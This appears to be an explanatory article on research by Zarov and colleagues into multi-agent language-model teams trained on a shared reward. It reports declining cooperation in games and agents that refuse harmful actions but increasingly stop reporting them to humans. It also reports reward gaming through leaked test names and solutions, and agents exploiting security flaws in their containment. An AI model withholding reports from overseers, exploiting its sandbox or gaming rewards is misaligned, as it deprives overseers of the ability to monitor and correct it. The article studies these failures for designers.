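Agents trained with a shared reward became less cooperative in at least one game. Zarov and colleagues tested saved versions of the model in a stag hunt, which has the same two kinds of equilibrium as the helping game under a shared reward. Eight agents each chose between a safe option, which always paid 4 tokens, and a better one, which paid only if at least six of them chose it. The share choosing the better option fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their reasoning, the agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payment rather than self-interest.

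In another game, agents decided how much of their money to put into a common pool. Contributions rose from 49% at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about 51%. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. So a designer can't assume that a team trained on a collective reward will cooperate when the reward changes.

### Refusing to do harm but reporting it less

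Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the agents would do something harmful and whether they would tell a human about it. They ran three scenarios 30 times on each of ten saved versions of the model, from step 50 to step 200.

In the first scenario, the agents could take control away from a committee of humans. In the second, a company wanted its engineers to sign a falsified safety report on a product that could catch fire. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack to get credit for a task that nobody could solve.

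| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control | None of 2,400 agents took it | All runs at step 50, at most 7% from step 100 |
| Falsified safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign in every version | 68% of engineers at step 50, 36–38% at steps 165–170, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs at step 50, at most 3% from step 150, none from step 186 |

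Refusal stayed nearly universal in all three. Reporting fell and stayed low in the first and third. In the second, it recovered to 68% by step 190, and the difference between the first and last versions is not statistically significant.

In most cases the agents still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, including many in which none did. This share then fell too, to 90% at steps 186–190 and 70% at step 200. From step 186, the agents applying the pressure ran on a different version of the model, so the later results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

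Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They hypothesize that the agents were never rewarded during training for reporting to someone outside the team, so they learned to keep to their own group. They state that their experiments do not isolate the cause.

The collective reward is only one possible explanation. A reward for each agent's own work would not have covered outside reports either, and the time limit discouraged anything that took time away from the task. Zarov and colleagues also point to earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or offered other ways to respond. Running a single agent on the same tasks would show whether sharing the reward matters. A team run that rewarded justified reports would test their hypothesis directly, and they plan to try such rewards.

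As with *CollabBench*, the lesson for designers is that training on a task's result can reduce communication that the result doesn't measure. In these tests, good refusal scores did not indicate this loss.

### Gaming the team's reward

A collective reward still has to measure the right thing in every environment. During training, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to 114 collections of environment code. Some public environments gave away the answers. SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, SWE-Gym left the correct repair in the project's version history, and a set of coding tasks from Xiaomi contained finished solutions on a separate branch of the code. Others were broken, such as TMax-15K, where 982 tasks lacked the reference programs they needed.

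Zarov and colleagues had checked the environments before training began, but they describe training as the real test, because increasingly capable teams were trying to maximise the reward. They kept auditing the attempts throughout the run. Any estimate of the work a shared reward requires should include these checks and repairs. The shared reward replaced the formulas for individual roles with one result to check per task, but checking that result reliably took an average of nearly three fixes for each collection they repaired.

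DeepSeek had similar trouble while training its model on agent tasks in general. Some agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the systems meant to contain them, and others obtained answers leaked through servers for downloading software packages. DeepSeek responded by tightening the limits on what each agent could access and counting any attempt in which an agent crashed its own environment as a failure.

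Sharing the reward can make such shortcuts spread faster. If one specialist finds a leaked answer and posts it on the message board, the team's total rises, and the update reinforces everything all nine agents wrote, including a teammate's decision to use the answer without asking where it came from. Rewarding each agent for its own output would limit the reinforcement to the agents that used the leak, but only if a program could score their outputs separately.
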